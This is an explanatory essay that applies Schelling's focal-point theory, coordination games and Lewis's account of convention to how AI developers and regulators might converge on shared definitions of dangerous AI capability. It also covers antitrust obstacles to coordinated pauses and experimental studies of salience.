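# Focal points and shared definitions of dangerous AI capability

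## Choosing a definition as a coordination game

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station and cannot phone each other may both walk to the big clock, because each thinks the other will probably do the same. Focal points are salient, meaning they stand out from the alternatives, whether by simplicity, uniqueness, precedent or name.

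Developers of the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the governments that regulate them face a choice with some of the same features. Each has to define when a model counts as dangerous. Each would often prefer to use the same definition as the others, but law, secrecy and rivalry make it hard to agree on one directly. Schelling's idea might predict which definitions they come to share, and might also explain how they could settle on one that is obvious but unsafe. Hardly anyone has applied it directly to AI definitions, so much of the argument starts from the general theory.

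### What a definition of danger settles

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) gives as examples the ability to manipulate people, to discover weaknesses in computer systems and to develop novel biological weapons. A definition of dangerous capability sets the threshold at which a developer must act, for example by tightening security, reporting to a government or halting training.

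Definitions take three main forms, and one law can use all three. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, such as 10²⁶, above which a rule covers a model. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, but it only indirectly indicates what the finished model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a pathogen, and someone has to test a model to judge whether it has reached that level. A reporting category is a class of event or risk that a developer must or may report, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

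Alaga and Schuett wanted developers to pause work whenever any one of them found a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and they called the danger threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. Ordinary models would trigger a very costly pause if the threshold were too low, while a dangerous model would pass if it were too high. They proposed no number, and they also left open whether architecture, size, training data or compute determines which other models count as "similar" to the one that failed. Developers would therefore also need a shared definition of similarity to know who has to pause.

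A common definition benefits even developers who would each have drawn the line elsewhere. It makes test results comparable. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists open technical standards for safety evaluations among the useful forms of collaboration for this reason, and adds that they make models easier to audit. A common definition also prevents a developer from gaining an advantage by using a laxer one to release sooner. One developer's release can lead others to accept more risk. Alaga and Schuett recall that Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A single definition that everybody knows also makes a breach recognisable. If each developer has its own wording, every alleged breach becomes an argument about the wording, which is a serious weakness where public pressure is the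 only means of enforcement.

### Two laboratories and two definitions

Suppose laboratories A and B each choose between a compute definition C and a test-based definition T, at the same time and without talking. Each gains 10 if they match and 0 if they do not. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured what a laboratory gains from a match. This is a coordination game because each player does better by matching the other and more than one match is stable. A stable match is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Both choosing C is an equilibrium because a laboratory that moved to T alone would get 0 instead of 10. Both choosing T is an equilibrium for the same reason.

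So the game has two equilibria, and the payoffs don't favour either. If each laboratory decides by tossing a coin, both choose C a quarter of the time and both choose T a quarter of the time, so they match half the time and earn 5 on average.

Private information about the other laboratory's plans does not guarantee coordination. Suppose A learns privately that B is leaning towards T. A would like to choose T, but B does not know what A has learned, so B may still expect A to choose C and may switch to C to match. Even if B finds out that A knows, A may not know that B has found out. This doubt disappears completely only with common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A focal point can partly substitute for common knowledge. Without communicating, each laboratory can consider which of the two options the other would think of, and expect the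 other to be doing the same.

Real laboratories usually prefer one definition to another. A may prefer C because it builds unusually capable models with little compute, so C would not cover most of its work. B may prefer T because it has a strong testing team. Both still want to choose the same definition, which makes this a mixed-motive game. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

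| | B chooses C | B chooses T |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses C** | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses T** | 0, 0 | 6, 10 |

Both matches are still equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each laboratory randomises in such proportions that the other has no reason to prefer either option. Let *q* be the probability that B chooses C. A expects 10*q* from C and 6(1 − *q*) from T, and these are equal when *q* = 3/8. By the same calculation A chooses C with probability 5/8. The chance of a match is then

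(5/8 × 3/8) + (3/8 × 5/8) = 30/64,

or about 47%, slightly worse than tossing coins in the first game. Each laboratory earns 3.75 on average. That is well below the 6 it would have had by giving way, so even the laboratory that ends up with its less preferred definition should welcome anything that settles the question.

### A strict definition and a loose one

In the two games so far, no meeting place is better than another. Now suppose two laboratories each choose between a strict definition, S, and a loose one, L. If both adopt S, each gets 9, because governments and customers trust them more. A laboratory that adopts L gets 7 whatever the other does. A laboratory that adopts S alone gets 0, because it bears the delay while its rival sells.

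| | B chooses S | B chooses L |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses S** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **A chooses L** | 7, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both matches are equilibria again. The match at S is payoff-dominant, meaning it is better for everyone. But a laboratory that thinks the other will choose S with probability *p* expects 9*p* from S and a certain 7 from L, so it should choose S only if *p* is greater than 7/9, or about 78%. At even odds, S is worth 4.5 and L is worth 7. This makes the match at L risk-dominant, meaning L is the less risky choice for a laboratory unsure what the other will do. Two laboratories can both prefer the strict definition, each know that the other prefers it, and still settle on the loose one because neither is confident enough that the other will choose the strict one.

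Coordinating on S is harder with more players. Suppose there are four laboratories, and S has a payoff of 9 only when all four adopt it. If each of the other three adopts S independently with the same probability, that probability must exceed 92% for S to be the fourth laboratory's better choice.

Much also depends on *x*, the payoff to a laboratory that is loose while its rival is strict, which the table sets at 7. For any *x* below 9, S is worth choosing only when *p* exceeds 7/(16 − *x*). At *x* = 8, a laboratory must already be more than 87.5% confident that its rival will choose S. Once *x* passes 9, L is better whatever the other laboratory does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma whose only equilibrium is for both to choose L. A focal point cannot help in that case, because each laboratory would choose L even if it were certain that the other would choose S.

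In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) argues that AI development as a whole has this second structure when certain payoff conditions hold. Each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would gain from shared restraint. If that is right, focal points can explain less, but they still matter. A laboratory can want to race and also want the same vocabulary as its rivals, much as competing manufacturers want the same units of measurement. Their interests conflict when the definition triggers burdensome duties, because every duty that slows a laboratory with a strict definition makes a loose one more attractive. Dasdan also accepts that repeated play can sustain cooperation if players are patient and detect and punish defection well enough. Detection is easier when everyone uses the same definition.

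None of these payoffs includes harm to outsiders. Suppose that loose definitions let through models whose misuse does 50 units of harm to the public. Neither laboratory bears that harm, so both equilibria remain and the required confidence stays at 78%. In the first game, the laboratories would have no more reason to coordinate on C even if it were far safer than T. A government can change the payoffs by making laboratories liable for some of the harm. If liability cut the payoff of L from 7 to 4, a laboratory would need to be only 44% sure that the other would choose S before choosing S itself, and S would become the less risky choice as well as the better one.

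### Why the laboratories cannot simply negotiate

Laboratories choosing a definition can communicate to different degrees. If they are silent, each can rely only on shared background: existing laws, published research, and the numbers that everyone in the field knows. If they make public statements, each publishes its definition or intention and the others read it, but they don't bargain. If they negotiate, they exchange offers and make commitments to one another.

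A public statement solves the first game, since everyone has seen it and has no reason not to match it. In the mixed-motive game it favours whoever speaks first. If A publicly commits to C, B gets 6 by following and 0 by refusing. A statement is less dependable when the choice is between S and L. With *x* at 7, a laboratory that plans to be loose gains nothing by hiding it. With *x* at 8, it earns more when its rival is strict, so it would announce S whatever it intended. The rival can work this out and discount the announcement. To reach S reliably, the laboratories would want commitments and some way to check them, which bring in antitrust law.

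Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They apply a per se rule to a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, and condemn these without hearing a justification. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so it risks falling under the per se rule. A laboratory that pauses on its own runs little risk, because a Section 1 case requires an agreement. The features that would make a pause hold, such as commitment, notification and verification, are also evidence that an agreement exists.

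It is less clear how antitrust law would treat an agreement on a definition alone. Felstead's earlier paper treats standard-setting and pausing as separate kinds of collaboration. It is reasonable to infer that laboratories risk little by agreeing how to measure a capability, and much more by agreeing what each will withhold once a model has it. However, not all antitrust specialists consider standards harmless. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one specialist thought that a standard-setting organisation might deal with AI safety under present law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

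A safety agreement might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different in kind, since its worst risks fall on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers have to advise on the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages, which deters even agreements that a court might eventually uphold.

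European law has a similar effect. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Alaga and Schuett note that even communication about plans to pause could breach it. They suggest that developers make their commitments independently, without discussing them, and pass warnings through a third party such as an auditor. A developer that follows this advice and still wants to match its rivals has to guess what they will do, which puts it in something close to Schelling's situation.

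Laboratories that coordinate through public statements may still face antitrust liability. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, after an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports and, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself (AsiaOne, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). These are allegations,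 and the public statements were not the only contact between the companies. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Still, if courts accepted the plaintiffs' theory, a laboratory that answered a rival's published definition with "we will use that too" would have to consider how a complaint might use that reply.

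Congress could remove the problem but has shown little sign of doing so. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, but according to the September complaint, Congress had still not enacted one. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

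Guidance from the enforcement agencies is more likely, and most of the Chamber's respondents saw value in it but opposed an exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Some lawyers think the companies exaggerate the obstacle. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the debate over a waiver.

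Trade secrets would limit negotiation even if antitrust law did not. To bargain seriously over a threshold, a laboratory would have to give its rivals valuable information about how close its unreleased models are to reaching it. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, which Felstead's earlier paper describes as a shortcoming. Antitrust law makes laboratories more reluctant to share, because exchanging competitively sensitive information can itself be an offence.

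Rivalry between states makes coordination harder. Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause, which Felstead quotes, include laboratories in several countries stopping under the same conditions and verifying that the others have stopped. But some of the current cooperation among American firms is directed against Chinese competitors. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) described the three companies sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect Chinese competitors who extract results from their models. According to an article at Just Security, fear of antitrust law holds back even this effort. A Chinese and an American laboratory that wanted to use the same definition of danger would have even fewer ways to communicate, and may have to rely mostly on silence and public statements.

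### Four routes to a shared definition

If two laboratories turn out to use the same definition, they may have got there in any of four ways.

Two laboratories that both adopt C may have converged independently on a focal point. In that case, each chose C without having seen the other's choice, because it expected the other to choose C. If each instead chose C because it judged C the best available measure, their choices would match even if neither had considered the other, and Schelling's theory would add nothing to the explanation.

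Two laboratories may share a definition because one copied the other. The later one may adopt the terms of a published policy to save effort, to avoid looking worse, or because regulators already understand the wording. It can see the first laboratory's choice, so it doesn't have to guess. In the mixed-motive game, the first mover gets 10 and the follower gets 6, so it matters who chooses first. Salience may still help explain why laboratories copied this policy and not another.

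Laboratories with similar definitions may have drawn on a common source or adviser. ARC Evals, an evaluation group, tested both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities before their release. Laboratories that take their tests from the same evaluator will tend to have the same thresholds, whether or not they care about matching. Alaga and Schuett favour a single auditor for several developers partly because it would apply the same danger threshold to all of them, and they expect agreement on a threshold to be harder if each developer hires its own. A statute is also a common source, and it carries penalties. It avoids the antitrust problem too, because, as Felstead observes, complying with a binding legal duty is not a conspiracy.

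Finally, they may have negotiated, directly or through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Negotiators can also be drawn to an obvious line near the end of talks, when each side wants to stop where the other will also stop. But they have heard each other's offers, so a match between their definitions is weak evidence that either side could have predicted the other's choice without talking.

Only independent convergence is a clear case of Schelling's mechanism. Readers can rarely distinguish it from the other three routes using the finished documents alone, because any of the four could put the same phrase in two safety policies. Telling the routes apart requires evidence from when the laboratories chose their definitions: which policy came out first, who advised both laboratories, whether their staff had met, and what each laboratory expected the other to do.

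## Schelling's account of lines that rivals recognise, 1960–2005

Enemies have trouble negotiating limits on a war because each may distrust the other's promises and fear that an offer to talk will look like eagerness to give in. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that they can still find limits if each works out what the other expects. He started with people who have no quarrel and only need to match each other's choices.

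### Puzzles with no correct answer

Schelling gave a few dozen people puzzles in which any answer was right if enough others gave it too. In the best-known puzzle, two people had to meet in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon.

| Puzzle | Commonest answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
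| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one square in a grid of 16 | Top left | 24 of 41 |
| Split $100 into two piles, as your partner will | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | About two-fifths |
| Name any sum of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Back the winner of a second ballot, after Robinson led the first by 29 votes to 28 | Robinson | 20 of 22 |

Two people picked at random from the heads-or-tails group would have matched about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for two people tossing coins. The number puzzle shows that matching differs from having the same tastes. When people simply pick a number, their choices are spread over favourites such as 3, 7 and 13. When they try to match, the most common choice is 1, because there is only one smallest number.

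Schelling then gave the players opposed interests. A and B again named heads or tails, but a match on heads paid A $3 and B $2, while a match on tails paid the reverse. This has the same structure as the mixed-motive game between the two laboratories. Most players again chose heads, including 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's, even though B earned less from a match on heads. The conflict still made coordination harder, since random pairs of these players would match only 58% of the time. In a three-player version, A, B and C had to write their letters in the same order, and the player whose letter came first earned the most. Fourteen of the 16 C's put themselves last. Based on the players' answers, a random trio would agree on ABC about 55% of the time, whereas three people ordering the letters at random would agree on any order only 3% of the time.

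Schelling's tax puzzle showed how easily framing can move a focal point. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a tax bill of $25 between them, without consulting each other. Most people chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. The problem is logically the same as dividing a sum of money, where nearly everyone chose equal halves. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people split the bill equally, because income no longer stood out. He concluded that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can make it less obvious by finding several definitions for every term.

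The puzzles are weak evidence. Schelling called the respondents an "unscientific sample", and some questions went to fewer than 20 people. He noted that Grand Central may have been the most common answer because the respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut. He also devised the puzzles, so the results can't show how often real situations contain an obvious answer. They do show that people can choose the same answer far more often than they would by chance, a result that economists later tested under controlled conditions.

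### A line that neither side would have chosen

Tacit bargaining is bargaining in which the parties cannot communicate fully, or would not trust an explicit agreement. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two commanders each had to send troops to a line on a map without knowing the other's orders. Each wanted as much territory as possible, but the troops would fight if their lines overlapped or left a gap. Of the 22 people who played one commander, 14 chose the river, as did a similar share of those who played the other. The 15 people who avoided the river drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them matched. A road might have served as well if the map had shown only one, but it had several roads and one river.

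The river may leave one commander with a much worse share. That commander still does best to accept it, because the other expects the river to be the boundary and any other line means a fight. The commanders don't have to think the river is a fair boundary, and they might not have proposed it in a negotiation.

Schelling thought that something similar happens even when the parties can talk. In most negotiations, both sides would accept any of a range of outcomes rather than leave with nothing. Suppose a negotiator has been demanding 60% of some gain but would take 45% if pressed. If the other side suspects this, it has a reason to push past any figure in between. If the negotiator offers to settle for 49%, the other side expects further concessions and waits for them. An offer to settle for 50% is easier to defend. The negotiator can answer a demand for a little more by asking "If not here,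 where?", because there is no other obvious place to stop below one half.

Schelling saw the influence of focal points in real agreements. The governments funding the United Nations' post-war relief agency argued at length over formulas before settling on 1% of gross national product each. Several Middle Eastern oil agreements quickly converged on a 50–50 split of royalties. These cases are suggestive, but power may also explain them. Schelling acknowledged that the United States had preferred the 1% formula from the start.

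A proposal can also become the focal point because it is the only one. In another puzzle, two players had to choose the same letter from five, and one had proposed R before the organiser cut off communication. Five of the eight people who had made the proposal stuck to R, as did eight of the nine who had received it. In Schelling's view, even rejecting such a proposal may not stop it from being the focal point, because a rejection without a rival proposal mainly proves that the other side heard it. If laboratories behave the same way, the first published definition of dangerous capability has an advantage even among rivals who criticise it.

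### Limits in war

In Europe, neither side used poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. Schelling regarded this as a largely tacit agreement and asked what else the two sides could have settled on. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some of these rules may have made sense, and some might have affected the two sides more evenly. But unlike "no gas", each leaves open how much gas is allowed, where and in what circumstances, so an enemy who can't ask has to guess.

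Geography supplied similar limits in the Korean War of 1950–53. The sea surrounded most of the battlefield, and the Yalu River marked the border with China. Although only a line of latitude, the 38th parallel had divided the two Koreas before the war and became a strong focus for a stalemate. American aircraft did not bomb air bases in China. Schelling (2005) recalled in *An Astonishing Sixty Years* that, in return, Chinese bombers flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips before attacking. The landings had no military purpose but kept to an unwritten rule that bombing raids started from North Korea.

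Foreign help to a country at war follows the same pattern. In the 1950s the United States sent equipment to the French forces in Indochina but no combat troops. Schelling estimated that one company of American infantry would look like deeper involvement in a war than $5 billion of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, although an economist could argue that equipment and soldiers are substitutes, so enough of one can replace any amount of the other.

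All of these are differences of kind: some gas or none, this side of the river or that, soldiers or supplies. Schelling gave several reasons why they hold better than differences of degree. On a continuous scale, each possible line has close neighbours that are about as good, so neither side can be confident that the other has picked the same one. A small breach of a line on that scale also reveals little about where the violator means to stop. Crossing a river for the first time is conspicuous, and a government that doesn't respond has no obvious next line to defend. Both sides know this, which gives each a reason not to cross. He compared this to giving up cigarettes, where more people manage to stop completely than to keep to a small daily ration, because after smoking one they have no particular reason to refuse the next.

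Limits based on differences of kind match the harm only roughly, and nuclear weapons are the clearest case. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. A rule designed to limit destruction would have limited the size of the explosion, allowing some nuclear weapons while forbidding some conventional ones. Schelling thought that no such rule could survive, because weapon sizes formed a continuum and the only limit obvious enough to go without saying was "no size, on any target."

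Schelling proposed a thought experiment in which several people each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who wrote simple, all-or-nothing limits would find matches and that people who wrote anything else would find few or none. He did not run the experiment, and he said that it would not prove which limits were stable, but it gives "obvious" a meaning that someone could test.

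Schelling also thought that governments could deliberately strengthen or weaken such a line. Using nuclear explosives to move earth in poor countries would make the weapons seem ordinary. An agreement to suspend nuclear tests would make them seem special, and even discussing a test ban at length might do the same. A first use in war would discredit the limit for good, and he doubted that the two sides could rely on it in the next war.

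### Why no one has used nuclear weapons since 1945

Schelling returned to the subject in his 2005 Nobel lecture in economics. By then sixty years had passed since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki without another use of nuclear weapons in war. He attributed much of this to a convention that nuclear weapons are different from other weapons, and he traced how the convention grew even though the American government at first tried to destroy it.

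In 1953 President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the line between nuclear and other weapons a "false distinction" and wanted to break it down. Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against military targets as one would use a bullet. Neither man succeeded in making the weapons ordinary. By 1964 President Johnson was saying publicly that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", and he appealed to the 19 years in which no country had used one. Schelling was struck by the number. Each year of non-use had added to the precedent, so a president who broke it would be giving up something earlier governments had built.

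Throughout the 1960s the Soviet Union officially held that a war in Europe could not stay non-nuclear. Yet it spent heavily on aircraft able to carry conventional bombs, which would have been useless in a war that was bound to turn nuclear. Schelling counted this as unacknowledged arms control, as real as a signed treaty. The Soviet Union later lost a war in Afghanistan without, as far as he knew, any public discussion of using nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

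The main rival explanation is deterrence. On this view, set out in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, leaders held back during the Cold War because a nuclear attack would clearly have brought nuclear retaliation, and they never saw a clear advantage in striking. Schelling accepted much of this. He said that restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union was "differently motivated", by fear of retaliation, and that his own examples concerned possible nuclear use against countries without such weapons. Deterrence explains those cases less well, because Afghanistan could not have retaliated in kind against the Soviet Union, nor North Vietnam against the United States. Fear of how another nuclear power would react may still have played a part.

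The political scientist Nina Tannenwald puts more weight on morality. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, she called the deterrence account "either wrong or incomplete", while allowing that luck had also played a part. In *Explaining non-use* (2009), she argued that a taboo, a shared sense that using nuclear weapons is forbidden, had inhibited governments from using them. This is compatible with much of what Schelling wrote, and he used the word "taboo" himself. His theory adds a reason why the prohibition covers everything nuclear and not only the largest weapons. Unlike the moral account, however, it does not readily explain restraint when a nuclear power fights a country with no nuclear weapons. The enemy has no matching restraint to offer, so the nuclear power would have to be coordinating with other nuclear powers or with its own later governments.

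The two accounts might also differ over what would follow a breach. A single use of nuclear weapons could destroy the line if it rests only on expectations, or strengthen it if it rests on horror. Schelling described both possibilities in 2005 and said that nobody knows which is right. The period of non-use shows that a simple line can last for decades despite powerful people's attempts to remove it. But deterrence, morality, habit and luck also contributed, and with only one such period to study, we can't tell how much was due to the line being obvious.

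### Lewis on precedent and common knowledge

The philosopher David Lewis turned Schelling's idea into a general theory in *Convention* (1969). *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces the book to Schelling's games of pure coordination, and notes that Lewis usually gets the credit for the first rigorous analysis of common knowledge. *Convention for One* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

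For Lewis, a convention is a pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation. Everyone follows the pattern, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided that the others do. Some other pattern would also have served if everyone had followed it instead, and all of this must be common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that driving on the right in the United States is a convention, whereas eating and sleeping are not, although everybody does them. People can follow a convention without ever having agreed to it, as in the encyclopedia's older example, from David Hume, of two men in a boat who fall into a common stroke without discussing it.

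Lewis's theory explains why precedent is so powerful. If people solved a coordination problem last year, even by accident, the same solution stands out this year because it worked before. Each person has a reason to repeat it and to expect the others to do so, and every repetition makes the next more likely. A convention can therefore outlast the circumstances that produced it, and can persist even after people discover a better one.

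On Lewis's account, people can have common knowledge without working through an endless series of thoughts about what others think that others think, which nobody could do. If an event is so public that everyone who sees it can also see that the others have seen it, the event gives them grounds for the whole series. For example, if two drivers can both see a barrier across the road, neither needs to wonder whether the other knows about it.

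*Convention for One* argues that even a single person can have conventions, which coordinate that person's past and future selves. Schelling's smoker is an example, and a laboratory might be another. A rule the laboratory set for itself two years ago binds its present managers more firmly if they can't reinterpret it a little at a time.

### Predictions about definitions of AI danger

Neither Schelling nor Lewis was writing about AI in these works, so what their theory implies for it has to be inferred. A serious objection to using the theory at all is that salience is easy to find after the fact. Almost any option is the simplest, oldest, roundest or most central in some respect, and once people have settled on it, an analyst can cite that respect as the reason.

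Schelling's own results show that focal points can be hard to predict. He wrote a version of the ballot puzzle in which Jones and Robinson tied at 28 votes each, and he expected people to struggle to match their choices. Instead, 16 of 18 chose Jones, apparently because Jones came earlier on the list. That explanation is plausible, but Schelling had not predicted it. He also warned that analysts may notice features that the players do not. Two mathematicians who lose each other in a shop might look for its geometric centre, while a married couple might go to the lost-property office because of a shared joke. Similarly, a quantity that seems obvious to machine-learning researchers may mean nothing to a legislator.

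The theory is therefore worth testing only if its predictions come before the evidence and some result could count against them. A fair test has to include the definitions nobody adopted as well as the ones that spread, and it should check whether the winning definition was simply the best measure of danger. Five predictions follow from the cases above.

1. Simple beats complex. A definition with one condition should spread further than one that combines several, even where the combination measures danger better. If laboratories independently arrived at the same long formula, that would count heavily against the theory.
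2. Kind beats degree. A rule about whether a model can do something at all should be easier to share than a rule about how much better it does it. Compute thresholds are at a disadvantage here, because training compute is a continuous scale.
3. Round beats exact. If a threshold has to sit on a continuous scale, it should settle on a round number. In Schelling's money puzzle, all but three of the 41 answers were powers of ten. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations should attract more followers than one of 7.3 × 10²⁵, even if the second had better evidence behind it.
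4. Precedent beats novelty. Developers and regulators should reuse categories from existing laws and policies, including categories that fit AI badly, before they adopt new ones designed for it. Copying would produce the same pattern.
5. Outwardly visible beats hidden. A definition should hold better if it depends on something that rivals and regulators can all observe, such as the release of a product, than if it depends on a confidential test. Where the danger arises before release, this would favour a line drawn too late.

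These predictions can conflict. A familiar category may be complicated, and a visible event may not match any difference in kind well. Schelling gave no rule for which quality matters most, so a definition with only one of them is a poor test of his account, whether or not people adopt it. The most informative cases are those where people chose between two definitions that differed mainly in one respect, or rejected the definition with most of these qualities.

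## Laboratory tests of focal points, 1990–2026

Schelling's respondents may have agreed partly because they shared tastes, although his number puzzle suggested that this was not the whole explanation. To measure how much agreement comes from trying to agree, an experimenter needs a second group who answer the same questions with no partner in mind. Economists began running such experiments in the 1990s, with money at stake, and then changed the payoffs to see when people could no longer match each other's answers.

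### Picking compared with matching

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put the same questions to two groups. The 88 people in one group could answer however they wished. The 90 in the other were each told to try to give the same answer as an anonymous partner in the room. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reproduces the results for four of the questions.

| Question | Commonest answer when picking | Commonest answer when matching |
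|---|---|---|
| Name any flower | Rose, 35% | Rose, 67% |
| Write down any colour | Blue, 39% | Red, 59% |
| Write down any year | 1971, 8% | 1990, 61% |
| Write down any positive number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |

On the flower question, the pickers' most common answer was even more common among matchers. On the other three questions, the two groups had different favourites. Fewer than 5% of pickers wrote the number 1, but it was the most common answer among matchers. Pickers who wrote 1971 may have been thinking of a birthday, while most matchers wrote 1990, presumably because it was the current year. These figures imply that two random pickers would name the same year at most 6% of the time, compared with at least 38% for two random matchers.

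This design partly answers the objection that analysts only call an option salient after it has won. The theory predicts that matchers' answers will be more concentrated than pickers' answers to the same question, and the experiment could show that to be false. But the comparison doesn't predict which answer will win, and nothing in Schelling's theory implied that red would overtake blue.

To test that, an experimenter has to commit to a rule in advance. A companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (Mehta et al., 1994), used games whose equilibria differed only in how the options were labelled. In some, two players separately assigned each circle on a page to one of two squares. The hypothesis was that they would choose the nearer square, and most did. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review, explains why experimenters usually vary labels and not payoffs.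 People may choose an equal or a large payoff because they like it, but they rarely have feelings about a label. Changing a label also leaves the game the same in standard theory, so any change in behaviour must be due to the label.

The strength of the effect depends on who is playing. In *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant in solving pure coordination*, Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021) gave similar questions to 308 officer candidates in the Swiss army and paid 30 Swiss francs for each match. When asked for a Swiss town, 63% of the first wave wrote Bern, the capital and the place where they were training. When asked for a number, candidates paired with strangers most often wrote 7, but two such candidates would have matched less than 9% of the time, compared with at least 20% in the earlier study. A prediction that a group will converge on the simplest option therefore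 needs to be tested with that group.

### Why obvious answers attract people

*How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* sets out Lewis's explanation that people may choose the salient option as a last resort when they have no better reason, or may expect others to do so. Economists later turned this into a theory of levels. A level-0 player picks whatever stands out, without thinking about the partner. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to the levels below, and so on. In a matching game, every level therefore picks what level 0 would pick. This theory fits the rose results well but the number results badly, because a player who expected the partner to pick without thinking should have written 7.

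In the theory of team reasoning, a player asks "what should we do?", looks for the rule that would work best if both players followed it, and follows it without first predicting what the partner will do. If two players are trying to write the same number, "write the smallest" is a better rule than "write your favourite", because people have different favourites and only one number is the smallest.

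The economist Michael Bacharach pointed out that people have to describe their options before they can reason about them. When two people try to pick the same car from Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, someone who sees only four makes has no reason to prefer one. Someone who sees one ordinary make and three luxury ones has a reason to choose the ordinary one, because two people who both do so are certain to match, while two who each pick a luxury make at random match a third of the time. Most people do choose Ford.

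A description is only useful if the partner has noticed it too. Suppose that two people must choose the same brick from twelve, of which nine are blue and three are red, and one of the blue bricks has a faint scratch. If both choose a red brick at random, they match one time in three. If one chooses the scratched brick, they match only if the other has also seen the scratch and chosen that brick. The scratch is therefore the better bet only when the chance that the partner has seen it is above a third. Similarly, a technical measure that singles out one definition of danger precisely may be a good meeting place for specialists and a poor one for a specialist and a legislator. (The bricks and this application are illustrations, not an experiment.)

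Bardsley and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, designed games to test the theory of levels against team reasoning. They ran one set of 14 questions in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham, with three instructions: pick an option, guess what a partner had picked, or try to choose the same option as the partner. If the theory of levels is right, people trying to match should choose the options that people guess others pick. Team reasoners may choose something else, usually the odd one out. In one game, matching on any of three options paid 10 and matching on the fourth paid 9. The most common choice was the 9. This makes sense for a team, because two players who each pick one of the 10s at random match a third of the time and expect 3.33 each, while two who choose the 9 get 9 each.

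Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in their Amsterdam experiment, but their Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. They concluded that how people reason depends on the setting, which makes it harder to predict a focal point from theory alone.

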